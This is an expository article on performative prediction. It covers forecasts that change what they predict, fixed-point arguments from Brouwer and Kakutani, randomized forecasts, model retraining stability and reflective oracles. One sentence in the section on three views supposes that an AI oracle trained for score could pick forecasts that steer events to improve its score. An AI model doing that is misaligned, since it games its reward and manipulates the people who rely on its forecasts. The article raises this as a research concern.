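# Randomizing predictions that influence what they predict

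## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A published prediction about people can change the event it describes. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Such a prediction is self-defeating. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), uses these examples to illustrate the two opposite effects. Researchers in machine learning call both kinds of prediction performative.

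The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this feedback made accurate economic forecasting impossible. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the public's reaction and announce a number that is still correct after everyone has heard it.

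Their reply works only if such a number exists, and sometimes none does. One proposed remedy is to choose the announcement at random, with suitable odds. Versions of this idea have appeared in the theory of self-referring computer programs, long-run forecasting, machine learning and research on the safety of AI systems that make forecasts. Researchers disagree about whether it solves the problem and, to some extent, about what the problem is.

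### The response function

Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p. Let f(p) be the true probability of the event once people have heard the announcement. We call f the response function. If nobody reacts, f(p) is the same number for every p, and the forecaster only has to find that number. If people do react, the true probability can depend on p. The announcement is correct only if f(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point of f, or a self-consistent prediction.

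*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple model of a mild case, an election in which a forecast of near-certain victory makes the leading candidate's supporters complacent. They stay home, and the race becomes closer. If the candidate would win with probability 90% when the forecast had no effect, then publishing a forecast p makes the true chance of winning f(p) = 0.9 − 1.6(p − 0.5)². A pollster who publishes 90% lowers the true chance to 64.4%. If the pollster publishes 64.4% instead, fewer supporters stay home and the true chance is 86.7%. But a forecast of about 77.7% produces a true chance of about 77.7%, so a self-defeating reaction does not by itself rule out a correct public forecast.

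The pollster found that number using f, which real forecasters seldom know. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 papers proved that a self-consistent forecast exists but did not explain how to find one efficiently.

### No right answer, or several

Now suppose an event happens exactly when its announced probability is at most one half, so f(p) = 1 if p ≤ 0.5 and f(p) = 0 if p > 0.5. For example, a town might sandbag its river whenever the announced chance of a flood exceeds 50%. Suppose the river always floods without sandbags and never floods with them. If the forecaster announces 30%, the town does nothing and the river floods, but if the forecaster announces 80%, the town puts up sandbags and there is no flood. Every announcement is wrong, and even the most accurate one, 50%, is off by 50 percentage points because the town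 does nothing and the flood is certain.

This is the threshold event. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced it in a form that differs only for a forecast of exactly one half, where the event doesn't happen. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses the form given here. Both papers use it to show what goes wrong when a forecaster simply learns from the latest result. Suppose the forecaster first announces 0. The flood comes, so the forecaster next announces 1. The town then sandbags, no flood comes, and the forecaster goes back to 0. The announcements alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and each is as wrong as a forecast can be.

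The opposite trouble is having too many consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

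The second part of the formula is the gap between the announcement and the truth. It vanishes when any of the three brackets is zero, which happens at p = 0.1, p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. Anywhere else the forecast is off:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

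The newspaper can print 10%, 60% or 90% and be exactly right each time, but the consequences for depositors are very different. A newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one of the three, although a forecaster trying to maximize a score may well have a preference. Small errors also affect the three forecasts differently. If the newspaper starts at 50% and keeps replacing its figure with the true chance that results from printing it, the figure moves to 47.6%, then 44.6%, then 41.0%, and continues towards 10%. If it starts just above 60%, it climbs towards 90%. It stays at 60% only if it starts at exactly 60%.

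### Choosing at random

Game theory has long had a standard answer to situations in which no definite choice is consistent. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers what happens when both players can predict each other perfectly. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second foresees this and chooses tails. But the first player foresees that too and chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction.

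The players can solve this problem with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with set probabilities. Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability q. The first player then wins with probability q by choosing heads and with probability 1 − q by choosing tails. Unless q is one half, the first player will take the better of these choices, and the second player will want to change strategy. If q is one half, the first player does equally well with either choice. The same reasoning applies with the roles exchanged, so when both players toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy, even if each fully knows the other's.

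The threshold event resembles this game in that the forecaster tries to match the outcome and the town's reaction produces a mismatch. An important difference is that the second player in Matching Pennies knows the probabilities but has to move before seeing how the coin landed, while the town reacts after hearing the forecast. Here, "the draw" means the forecast actually announced, and "the odds" means the probabilities with which the forecaster picked it.

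### Judging a forecaster

A single probability is hard to mark right or wrong, since a 70% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other figure used. This is a minimum standard. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces 30% every day is calibrated but gives no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Yet a forecaster who always gives the same number for the threshold event can't meet even this standard. For example, if the forecast is 50% every year, the river floods every year.

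Proper scoring rules instead reward honesty in each individual forecast. A common one penalizes the forecaster by the square of the error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The squared-error rule is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

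All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. When it does, a forecaster can improve the score by choosing a report that makes the outcome easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some response functions have exactly one fixed point, yet an inaccurate report earns a higher expected score than reporting that fixed point.

### What the fixed-point theorems require

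The election and the bank run have self-consistent forecasts, but the threshold event has none because f jumps. A theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees a fixed point whenever a continuous function maps a suitable set into itself. Continuous means, roughly, that a small enough change in the announcement produces only a small change in the result. The set has to be bounded, include its own edges and be convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The probabilities from 0 to 1 and the probability forecasts over any finite list of outcomes both meet these conditions, so a self-consistent forecast can be missing only if f is discontinuous.

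With a single probability, a drawing is enough to prove the theorem, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use one to explain the 1954 argument. The drawing is a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The graph of f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the graph can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal at least once. The graph for the bank run touches it three times. The graph for the threshold event runs along the top of the square as far as 0.5, then jumps to the bottom, so it gets from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it.

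Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem in 1941 to rules that allow a whole set of responses to each input. On the same kind of underlying set, his theorem has three requirements:

- Every input has at least one permitted response.
- The permitted responses to any one input form a convex set, so that whatever lies between two permitted responses is permitted as well.
- If a series of inputs and permitted responses closes in on some limit, the limiting response is permitted at the limiting input.

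Under these conditions, at least one input is among its own permitted responses. John Nash used the theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The coin tossing in Matching Pennies is one example.

To meet Kakutani's conditions, the threshold event needs more permitted responses at 0.5. Announcements just below 0.5 lead to an outcome of 1 and those just above lead to 0, so the condition about limits requires both 1 and 0 to be permitted at 0.5. Neither equals 0.5, so there is still no fixed point. Convexity then requires every value between 0 and 1 to be permitted as well. In the drawing, these values form a vertical line that closes the gap and crosses the diagonal at 0.5, which is the fixed point.

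The vertical line so far changes only the drawing, since the town still floods for certain after an announcement of 50%. Randomizing the announcement gives the line a meaning. The forecaster can toss a fair coin each year and announce 50% on heads and 51% on tails. The river then floods only after heads, so over many years it floods about half the time. The average announcement is 50.5%, and the forecaster can bring it as close to 50% as anyone likes by moving the two figures closer together. Changing the odds of the coin can produce any other flood frequency between 0 and 1, so probabilities fill in the values that the jump left out.

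The forecaster is now calibrated to within half a percentage point if 50% and 51% count as the same forecast. If they count as different forecasts, the forecaster is very poorly calibrated, because there was a flood every time the announcement was 50% and never when it was 51%.

### Three views of the remedy

If f is continuous, a definite self-consistent forecast exists. Some, following Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, hold that randomness is therefore unnecessary, because realistic responses are smooth and the threshold event is an artificial case. How artificial it is is an empirical question, and institutions that act on thresholds routinely create jumps. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and Farina and Perdomo point to evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

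Others think jumps are common enough to need a remedy and that randomness provides one. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a program that requests a prediction of its own output and then outputs the opposite. Any definite prediction would be wrong, but a random one, with both answers equally likely, leads to no contradiction. Farina and Perdomo show that a random mixture of models can be stable on the threshold event even though no single model is. Perdomo makes the most general claim for forecasts, proving that a forecaster allowed to randomize can achieve a form of calibration however abruptly people respond, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range.

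Yet the same paper provides the main argument for a more skeptical position, that self-consistency is the wrong goal. Perdomo constructs a case in which the forecasts pass very demanding calibration tests but explain none of the variation in outcomes, even though other forecasts would have led to outcomes that were much easier to predict. The bank run illustrates a related problem. A forecast of 90% is perfectly self-consistent, but printing it doesn't help readers when the newspaper could equally well have printed 10%.

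Much of the disagreement is about what people react to. If they respond to the draw, as the town does, randomizing changes how often the event happens. If they know the odds and respond to those, the forecaster may again face the original problem of a single public quantity and a response that jumps. Markets and experiments can help to settle how sharply real people respond to forecasts. Another dispute is about AI oracles, systems that only answer questions or make forecasts. Some researchers have proposed them as a safer design than systems that pursue their own goals. But an oracle trained to score well could learn to pick forecasts that steer events in ways that improve its score, and it is far from clear that randomizing its forecasts would remove that incentive.

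## The view that a smooth response makes randomness unnecessary

Morgenstern's 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") attacked the Harvard Economic Service, which looked for regular patterns in a set of business curves. Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex to contain such patterns, but his main objection was that forecasts defeat themselves, a problem better statistics could not solve. He illustrated it with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at a station on the way. But a clever Moriarty foresees that, so Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends.

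The chase has the structure of Matching Pennies, with Moriarty as the player who wants the choices to match. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later resolved it in their 1944 book on game theory by letting both men choose at random. The economists who took up the forecasting problem in 1954 did not use randomness. They considered whole markets and electorates instead of a single opponent, and they assumed that a small change in the forecast would change the result only slightly.

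### A forecast price

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied the market for a single commodity, where suppliers act on the price they expect and a published forecast changes that expectation. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarizes their model as p = R(P), where P is the published price and p is the price that follows. R is a response function for prices instead of probabilities. If R is continuous and bounded, at least one price will come true if published. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is to work out privately what will happen. Someone who can do that, and can also predict how people will react to the forecast, can publish a correct one.

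To find a correct forecast, the forecaster has to know how far people believe forecasts as well as how the market works. Palacio-Vera points out that a correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. Suppose the price of wheat in dollars will be 12 minus half the price that farmers expect, because farmers who expect a high price plant more. If they fully believe the forecast, the correct one is $8, since 12 − 4 = 8. But if they expect the average of the forecast and last year's price of $6, a forecast of $8 leads them to expect $7, and the price turns out to be $8.50. The correct forecast is now $8.40, because farmers then expect $7.20 and the price is $8.40.

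In one respect his own model is more encouraging, because a forecast can eventually come true even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believed it. The model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people move their expectations part of the way towards what happened. If enough of them are hermits, behavior settles at a level that doesn't depend on anyone's initial expectations, and a forecast of that level eventually comes true. This fails if everyone is a hermit and fully corrects the last error each time, because behavior then swings back and forth forever. When everyone is a tracker, any forecast comes true if it is fully believed, but it can be badly wrong if it is only half believed.

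Economists have disagreed about how far the 1954 result extends. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating predictions of social events have at least one correct version. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, had concluded that in an economy with many markets and uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

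### Simon's election

Simon applied the same idea to opinion polls. Voters who move towards the leading candidate produce a bandwagon effect, and those who move towards the trailing candidate produce an underdog effect. Researchers still study both effects. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to quick, heuristic thinking and the underdog effect to concern for fairness.

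Simon's argument has four steps:

1. A private poll measures the share of the vote that a candidate would get if nobody published a forecast.
2. Publishing a forecast P changes some votes, so the actual share V depends on P.
3. Both P and V lie between 0% and 100%.
4. If V changes continuously with P, Brouwer's theorem applies, and for at least one P the result V equals P.

The pollster should publish that P, which will usually differ from the private figure.

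Suppose the private poll gives the candidate 52%, and each percentage point by which the published figure P exceeds 50% changes the candidate's vote share V by k points. Then V = 52 + k(P − 50), limited to the range 0 to 100. A negative k is an underdog effect and a positive k is a bandwagon effect.

| Reaction | Result if the pollster publishes 52% | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mild underdog effect, k = −0.5 | 51% | 51.3% |
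| Strong underdog effect, k = −1.5 | 49% | 50.8% |
| Mild bandwagon effect, k = 0.5 | 53% | 54% |
| Strong bandwagon effect, k = 1.5 | 55% | 0%, 46% and 100% |

With a strong underdog effect, a pollster who publishes the private figure of 52% names the wrong winner, because the forecast makes the candidate lose. A pollster who publishes 50.8% gets both the winner and the share right. The 1954 argument is most persuasive here, because one definite number still comes true even though the reaction is strong enough to reverse the outcome. The strong bandwagon effect has the same weakness as the bank run, because there are three correct forecasts. The candidate loses under two of them and wins under the other.

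Suppose the pollster doesn't know k and just publishes the latest result every week. With the mild underdog effect, the published figures run 52, 51, 51.5, 51.25 and so on, approaching 51.3. With the strong effect, they run 52, 49, 53.5, 46.75, 56.9, and the swings grow until the forecasts alternate between 0% and 100%, even though a correct forecast of 50.8% exists.

### Whole voters and smooth curves

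In the 1980s the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. Votes and the digits of a published poll are whole numbers, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't hold for a list of separate points. Aubert also doubted that pure mathematics can establish facts about the world, even facts about what is possible. And he thought the proof was redundant, since pollsters had already published election forecasts that came true.

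*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes the related criticism that Simon's proof depends mostly on assumptions about society and very little on mathematics. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997), more than forty years after the election paper.

Aubert was right about the theorem, but in a large electorate this makes little practical difference. With the mild underdog effect, the exact fixed point is 51⅓%. If a pollster limited to one decimal place publishes 51.3%, the result is 51.35%. That error of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the sampling error of any ordinary poll. In general, rounding to a fine scale adds little error as long as the response is not very steep.

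A more serious version of the objection is that many people's abrupt responses can add up to a nearly smooth one. Each driver in Palacio-Vera's traffic example takes road A only if the expected share of drivers on it is below a personal cutoff, so each driver's response jumps at that cutoff. Suppose there are 10,000 drivers whose cutoffs are spread evenly between 40% and 60%. A published forecast of 45% then sends 75% of them to road A, a forecast of 55% sends 25%, and a forecast of 50% sends exactly half, so the 50% forecast is correct. If all the drivers have the same cutoff of 50%, the combined response is a single jump and no forecast is correct.

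The case for smoothness is strong for voters, consumers and drivers, because they differ in what would change their minds. It is much weaker when one official or rule decides for everybody, as in the town with the sandbags, or when there is a single opponent like Moriarty.

### Retraining a model until it settles

A company that uses a predictive model often acts much like the pollster who publishes last week's result. It deploys the model, collects new data that include people's reactions, and fits the model again. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out conditions under which this procedure converges. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so it is the counterpart of a fixed point for a single forecast.

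Their theorem uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε measures how strongly people react. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they bring about are at most εd apart. The measure of distance between two bodies of data is the least average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. A change of one unit in either alters the slope by at most β.
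- The strong convexity γ sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. At a distance D from the best model, the slope is at least γD.

Under the theorem, if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The reason takes a few lines. Start with two models a distance d apart and retrain each on its own data. The two bodies of data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the average loss at any given model differs between them by at most βεd. Take the retrained version of the second model. On its own data it is the best model, so the slope there is zero, and on the first model's data the slope at the same place is at most βεd. But if it lies a distance D from the best model for the first model's data, the slope must be at least γD. Therefore γD ≤ βεd, which means that D ≤ ρd. (This is the case in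 which the parameters can take any value. Limits on the parameters complicate the algebra but leave the result unchanged.)

Retraining thus multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ, which makes it a contraction. There can't be two different stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. Each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the steps shrink fast enough for the models to converge to a single one. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model at least a thousandfold. The same reduction can take 66 rounds with ρ = 0.9 and nearly 700 with ρ = 0.99.

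For the pollster, who predicts one number and minimizes squared error, β and γ are equal and ρ is the size of k. This explains why republishing the latest result worked for the mild underdog effect, with ρ = 0.5, and failed for the strong one, with ρ = 1.5.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate stability with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast and on a feature x, which is either +1 or −1. For example, the chance of heads could be 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2θx when the model forecasts 0.5 + θx. If the first model has θ = 0, retraining changes θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and the values approach 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model forecasts a 75% chance of heads when x = +1, and the true chance is 75%.

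This stable model has an average squared error of 0.188. The performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces, has θ = ⅓ and an error of 0.183. But Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that, for a strongly convex loss that doesn't change too abruptly with the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one when people react weakly. A company that retrains as usual then ends up with a single model that is both stable and nearly optimal.

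### What happens without the conditions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their counterexamples, the reaction can be arbitrarily weak. The model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is proportional to yθ. The only stable model is θ = 0. From any other start, retraining ends up alternating between −1 and 1, however small ε is. This happens because the loss has no curvature, so even a slight shift in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other.

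A company can add curvature through regularization, a penalty on large parameters. This raises γ and lowers ρ, so in principle enough regularization will make retraining converge. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the penalty can remove the meaningful stable models. The resulting model may be stable mainly because the penalty leaves it little freedom to respond to the data.

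A stable model can exist even when retraining fails. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that one exists whenever the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the permitted parameters form a bounded convex set that includes its edges. This theorem is the machine-learning counterpart of the 1954 results, and it holds however large ρ is. It doesn't cover responses that jump, because their sensitivity isn't finite.

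### Wisconsin's cutoff

Wisconsin's public schools are a well-studied case of officials acting on a cutoff. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time, then applied cutoffs to that estimate to sort students into risk categories. The state advised schools to prioritize students in the high-risk category.

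In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined whether the label changed what happened to the students. They used data on over 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021 and a method called regression discontinuity, which here compares students just on either side of a cutoff. These students have almost the same predicted risk, but only those on one side carry the higher-risk label. If graduation rates differ abruptly at the cutoff, the label and whatever schools did about it are the likely cause.

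The predictions sorted students well. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those labeled high-risk. But those groups differ in many ways, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the label. The estimated effect of the high-risk label at the cutoff was a 5% increase in the chance of graduating on time, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. That interval includes zero, as did the interval for only the schools that actively used the system.

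Farina and Perdomo cite this as evidence of a jump, and their *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) calls the usual smoothness conditions "patently false in practice". The Wisconsin numbers are too uncertain to support so strong a claim, since they are compatible with either a moderate jump or none. The system was also a fairly weak test, because schools received no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and the state did not systematically record what they did. A hospital that gives a drug to every patient above a fixed level of predicted risk would probably produce a much clearer jump.

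Even if the best estimate is right, a jump of that size rules out a correct definite forecast in only a limited range of cases. Suppose schools help every student whose announced chance of graduating is below 80%, and the help adds five percentage points. A student who would have a 70% chance without help can get a correct forecast of 75%, and a student with a 90% chance can get a correct forecast of 90%. Only students whose chance without help is between 75% and 80% can't get a correct forecast. If a student's chance without help is 78%, announcing 78% brings help that raises the chance to 83%, but announcing 83% brings no help, so the chance stays at 78%.

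No forecast is exactly right for this student, but 80% is wrong by only two points. When the response jumps across the diagonal, some forecast at or next to the cutoff is wrong by no more than about half the size of the jump. Here that is at most 2.5 percentage points, whereas for the threshold event it is the full 50 points. Defenders of definite forecasts can accept that real responses jump and still hold that most jumps are too small to justify randomizing. This argument is much less convincing when the intervention is powerful, as sandbags are against a flood.

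### When a single stable model is too hard to find

Even when the response is smooth, a stable model can be hard to compute. When ρ is above 1, a stable model exists under the conditions above, but retraining may not reach it. Anagnostides and colleagues found that computing one by any method is PPAD-hard in general.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution must exist but may be very hard to find. A typical one is to find the end of a route through a network of one-way streets, where each junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. If the route starts at a junction with a street out and none in, it must end somewhere. It can't go on forever because the network is finite, and it can't loop because then either some junction would have two streets leading in or the starting point would have one. But the network may have more junctions than anyone could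 ever visit, and no known shortcut finds the end of the route in every such network.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is equivalent to this problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in the class PPAD. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist, though nobody has proved that they don't.

Anagnostides and colleagues show the connection with a simple construction. Take any continuous rule T that turns a list of numbers x into another list T(x) within the same limits, and suppose that a fixed point of T is hard to find. Choose a loss for which the best model just copies the data. Then let people respond to a model x with the data

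(1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where λ is a small positive number. The data are mostly a copy of the model, with a small step towards T(x). The model is stable exactly when the step is zero, so that T(x) = x, and anyone who finds a stable model has also found a fixed point of T.

ρ exceeds 1 by at most λ times the sensitivity of T, so if λ is small, the response is hardly more sensitive than plain copying. But a small λ also shrinks errors. With λ = 0.1, a model that is within 0.001 of being consistent may miss a fixed point of T by 0.01. The problem is therefore hard even when ρ is barely above 1, but only if the answer must be correspondingly accurate. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that one version of the problem, with a tolerance of 0.001, is PPAD-hard even if ρ is never more than about 1.07.

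That version is otherwise about as simple as possible. The loss is quadratic, and the data respond to the model by an affine rule, meaning fixed multiples of the parameters plus constants. If the parameters could take any value, ordinary linear algebra would solve the problem. It is hard because every parameter must lie between 0 and 1, and solving it requires finding which parameters are at those limits. The same researchers also proved hardness for other reasonable limits on the parameters, such as confining them to a ball.

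The change from easy to hard is abrupt. If ρ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly the fourth power of the tolerance, the algorithm by Anagnostides and colleagues finds an approximately stable model efficiently, even to high accuracy. An algorithm by Diakonikolas can handle a larger excess, proportional to the tolerance, but takes much longer to reach high accuracy. The hardness result begins at this larger excess, up to a constant factor. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without any assumption about PPAD, that a method that learns about people's reactions only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds.

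These results describe the worst case for models with many parameters. The pollster facing a strong underdog effect has ρ = 1.5 but only one number to find. If publishing 50% leads to 52% and publishing 52% leads to 49%, the correct forecast lies in between. Trying 51% gives 50.5%, so the correct forecast is between 50% and 51%, and halving the range a few more times gets very close to 50.8%. No comparable method works for a model with thousands of parameters, because the possible answers don't lie along a single line.

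Farina and Perdomo show that when ρ is at most 1, a suitable stable mixture can be averaged into a single stable model, so randomness isn't essential. When ρ is above 1, a company with a large model may know that a non-random solution exists but have no practical way to compute it. A random mixture could then be useful even though people respond smoothly.

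## The view that random answers resolve self-reference: reflective oracles

A computer program can react to a prediction far more abruptly than an electorate can, because differences among voters smooth the electorate's response. For example, a program can request a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that random answers can be consistent for this program and every other program at the same time. They wanted to explain how ideally rational agents could reason about each other, and their result also gives a new account of where the random choices in game theory come from.

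### Why programs cannot predict each other

Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks about Westley.

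A cleverer method than running the code would not help. Suppose a program could predict the output of any other program. Someone could then write a program that obtains a copy of its own code, using a standard technique, applies the predictor to it, and outputs the opposite of the prediction. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no such predictor can exist.

Computer scientists often study what programs could do with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer alone. A halting oracle, for example, tells whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A program with a halting oracle could predict every ordinary program, but it could not in general predict other programs that use the halting oracle. For the same reason, no oracle can give definite predictions of all the programs that can consult it. This limit matters in games because the players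 are on equal terms, so any oracle that one player can consult is available to the others.

### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. The programs can also toss coins with any rational probability of heads. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The answer O(M, p) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

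- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 0.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies and the oracle can answer at random, with any odds. Each answer is independent of the others, even when two programs submit the same query.

An answer of 1 therefore guarantees only that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 that it is at most p. When the probability is exactly p, both statements are true, so a random answer cannot be false. A program can still find M's probability to any precision by querying 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten queries are enough to find it to within a thousandth.

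### The liar program

The program that contradicts its own prediction can now be written as M = 1 − O(M, 0.5). M queries the oracle on whether M is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 0.5, the first condition would require x = 1, but then 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were less than 0.5, the second condition would require x = 0, but then 1 − x would be 1. That leaves x = 0.5, where M outputs 1 exactly half the time, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random.

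The definition allows any odds at the boundary, but the program can determine them. If M calls the oracle with 0.7 instead of 0.5, it must output 1 exactly 70% of the time, so the oracle must answer 1 exactly 30% of the time. Other programs leave the odds open. For example, N = O(N, 0.5) copies the oracle's answer instead of reversing it. An oracle is right about N if it always answers 1, always answers 0, or gives each answer half the time at random. N therefore has three consistent predictions, as the bank run does.

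The liar program M reacts to each answer as the town reacts to each flood forecast. The oracle avoids contradiction because its answers concern the program's odds before the call, not what the program will do after receiving a particular answer. Anyone who saw the answer that M received would know M's output for certain, but making a separate call with the same query would reveal nothing about that output, because the calls are independent.

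### Why a reflective oracle exists

Finding the right odds for one program is simple, but an oracle needs odds for infinitely many programs that may all ask about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such odds exist using Kakutani's theorem. Imagine an infinite table of numbers between 0 and 1. For each query it has an entry Q(M, p), the supposed probability that the oracle answers 1. For each program it has an entry V(M), the supposed probability that the program outputs 1. The entries can start out completely wrong. A new table counts as a permitted response to the old one if it follows two rules:

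1. The new Q(M, p) is 1 if the old V(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it equals p.
2. The new V(M) comes from running M for a single step. If M stops, V(M) is its output. If M tosses a coin, V(M) is the average of the old entries for the two programs that M could turn into, weighted by the odds of the coin. If M calls the oracle, the weights come from the old Q. After any other step, V(M) is the old entry for the program that M has become.

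A table that is a permitted response to itself describes a reflective oracle. The first rule ensures that its Q entries satisfy the two conditions, and applying the second rule step by step shows that V(M) is the true probability for any program that is certain to stop. For the liar program, the second rule gives V = 1 − Q, so the first rule allows only V = Q = 0.5.

Kakutani's requirements all hold. Every table has a permitted response, and the permitted responses form a convex set because each entry is either fixed or free to take any value from 0 to 1. For the requirement about limits, suppose a sequence of V(M) values approaches a number above p. The values are eventually all above p, so the new Q(M, p) is 1 from then on and in the limit. If the values approach p itself, any limit of Q is allowed. Since the table is infinite, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem.

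This works because the oracle can randomize. If it had to give a definite answer when V(M) equals p, only 0 and 1 would be allowed there, and the set would have the same gap as the threshold event.

The proof also establishes the stronger result that one can fix the odds for some queries arbitrarily and still find odds for all the others that satisfy the two conditions.

### An agent that makes one call

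Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that follows causal decision theory. This theory recommends the action with the best expected effects, which one works out by changing the action and leaving alone everything that it doesn't influence. Suppose an agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, and that these amounts have utilities of 0.8 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Let U(0) and U(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions. Now write a program E that works out the consequences of both actions and outputs 1 with probability

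(1 + U(1) − U(0)) / 2.

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. Here it is (1 + 0.6 − 0.8)/2 = 0.4. The agent consists of a single call, A = O(E, 0.5). Since 0.4 is less than 0.5, the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions were equally good, the output could harmlessly be random. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best so far with the next one until none are left.

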